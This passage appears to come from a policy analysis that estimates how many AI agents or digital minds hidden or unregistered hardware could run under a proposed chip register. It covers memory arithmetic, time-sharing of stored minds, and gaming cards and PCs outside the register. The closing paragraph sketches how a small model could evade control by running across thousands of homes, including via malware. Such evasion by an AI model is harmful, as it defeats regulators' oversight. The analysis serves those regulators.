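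The measured figure is far lower. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures for this model as 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a recent Blackwell chip. The testing firm Artificial Analysis defines such a count as the most agents a system can serve while each gets a set speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second.

Memory probably explains much of the gap. At half a byte each, the model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 328 for all the sessions. The sessions can be long, with a median input of 88,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis's tests. Eight B200s leave 640 gigabytes, nearly twice as much, although their total memory is only 28% larger. SemiAnalysis found that the B300, with 50% more memory than the B200, could handle more work. The simple arithmetic also leaves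 out the time spent processing each session's input and attending to earlier text.

A hidden stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents could therefore run about 920,000 of these agents if it consisted entirely of H200s, or about 15 million if it consisted entirely of GB300s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. For the full register's bound of 210,000 H100-equivalents, the figures are about 290,000 and 4.8 million. A regulator should record the model of each missing chip, because an estimate of the number of agents based only on the H100-equivalent total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

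The hidden chips could run fewer agents if the models were larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected HBM shipments to estimate that all the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's most capable models, they estimated that the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, this corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. By the same ratio, the hidden GB300s could run about 270,000 to 1.3 million agents with these models, instead of 15 million.

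#### Shared and separate weights

Batching helps only when many minds share the same weights. If each mind had learned different things and stored them in its own weights, the chips would have to hold a separate copy for each. At 800 gigabytes a copy, 660,000 H100s could hold about 66,000 minds. Emulations of different people would presumably need separate copies too.

The law would also have to define what counts as one mind. A thousand sessions of one model might be a thousand minds or one mind doing a thousand things, and we can't tell which from the hardware accounts.

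### Why the count is not a ceiling

Dividing computing capacity by the amount one mind needs gives the number of minds that can run continuously at human speed. An operator could run more minds by slowing them down. If 660,000 H100-equivalents can run 650,000 minds at human speed, they can run 6.5 million at a tenth of that speed, as long as there is enough memory.

The minds could also take turns running. An operator could keep 65 million minds on ordinary disks and run each for an average of one day in every hundred. Disks are cheap, and a register of AI accelerators wouldn't include them.

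The computing capacity of a hidden stock therefore limits mind-time, the total experience or thought the stock can produce. In this example, the limit is 650,000 mind-years per year, however many minds share them. The chips' memory limits how many minds can be loaded at once, but neither memory nor computing capacity limits how many are in storage.

Mind-time is probably the most relevant of these quantities if the concern is suffering. If every mind had a vote, an operator might need to load each one only long enough to cast its vote, so a small hidden stock of chips could affect an election far more than one would expect from its mind-time. A law that capped the number of existing minds would be the hardest to enforce by accounting for chips.

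### Hardware outside the register

All these figures leave out hardware that the register was never meant to cover. The second illustration assumes that all 52 million H100-equivalents are registered. If the MIRI draft's threshold exempted clusters of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents, and those clusters held the same share of the stock as in the two plausible cases for the end of 2025 (0.65% to 3.4%), they would contain about 340,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is larger than the full register's error of 210,000.

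Gaming cards are probably a larger omission. Epoch AI's sales estimates exclude them, although some people use them for AI. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a fifth of an H100. A typical card is much slower, perhaps 30 trillion. If manufacturers ship about 35 million desktop cards a year and owners keep them for four years, then

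140 million cards × 30 trillion ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 4.2 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the estimate of 4.2 million. Its gaming sales were about $11 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. At the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000, that would buy cards with the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, or 4.8 million over four years at that rate. Older cards gave less speed for the money, which lowers the total, but Nvidia receives less than the shop price for each card, which raises it. The true figure could easily be half or twice 4.2 million.

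Ordinary processors add less per machine, but there are far more of them. If 1.5 billion personal computers can each perform a trillion operations a second, together they equal about 1.5 million H100s. Phones might add the equivalent of several million more H100s, though their small memories and batteries make them poor hosts.

| Hardware outside the register | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| AI chips in clusters of 16 or fewer | 340,000 to 1.8 million |
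| Gaming cards | about 4.2 million |
| Personal computers | about 1.5 million |
| Total | about 6 million to 7.5 million |

With public data alone, the possible error for the end of 2026 is 11.5 million, which is larger than all this outside hardware. The outside hardware becomes the larger problem once the register's error falls below about 12% to 14% of the stock. With the full register, the outside hardware has roughly 30 times the capacity of the chips missing from the accounts, so an operator who could use 3% of it would have about as much computing power as all the missing chips.

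Whether anyone could use that much depends mainly on how large a mind is. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights at half a byte each would take 25 cards, with no room left for sessions. Home internet connections are far too slow for one large mind split between homes to run at anything like normal speed. A 100-terabyte emulation would need more than 3,000 such cards in one place, which would be expensive and draw nearly two megawatts.

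A mind that fitted on a single card would be much harder to control. Its operator could run one copy in each of thousands of homes without fast links between them, perhaps by renting time from the cards' owners or infecting their computers with malware. Open models small enough to run on one gaming card have recently trailed the best AI models by about a year or less, so a regulator can't assume that only data-centre hardware will be able to run digital minds.
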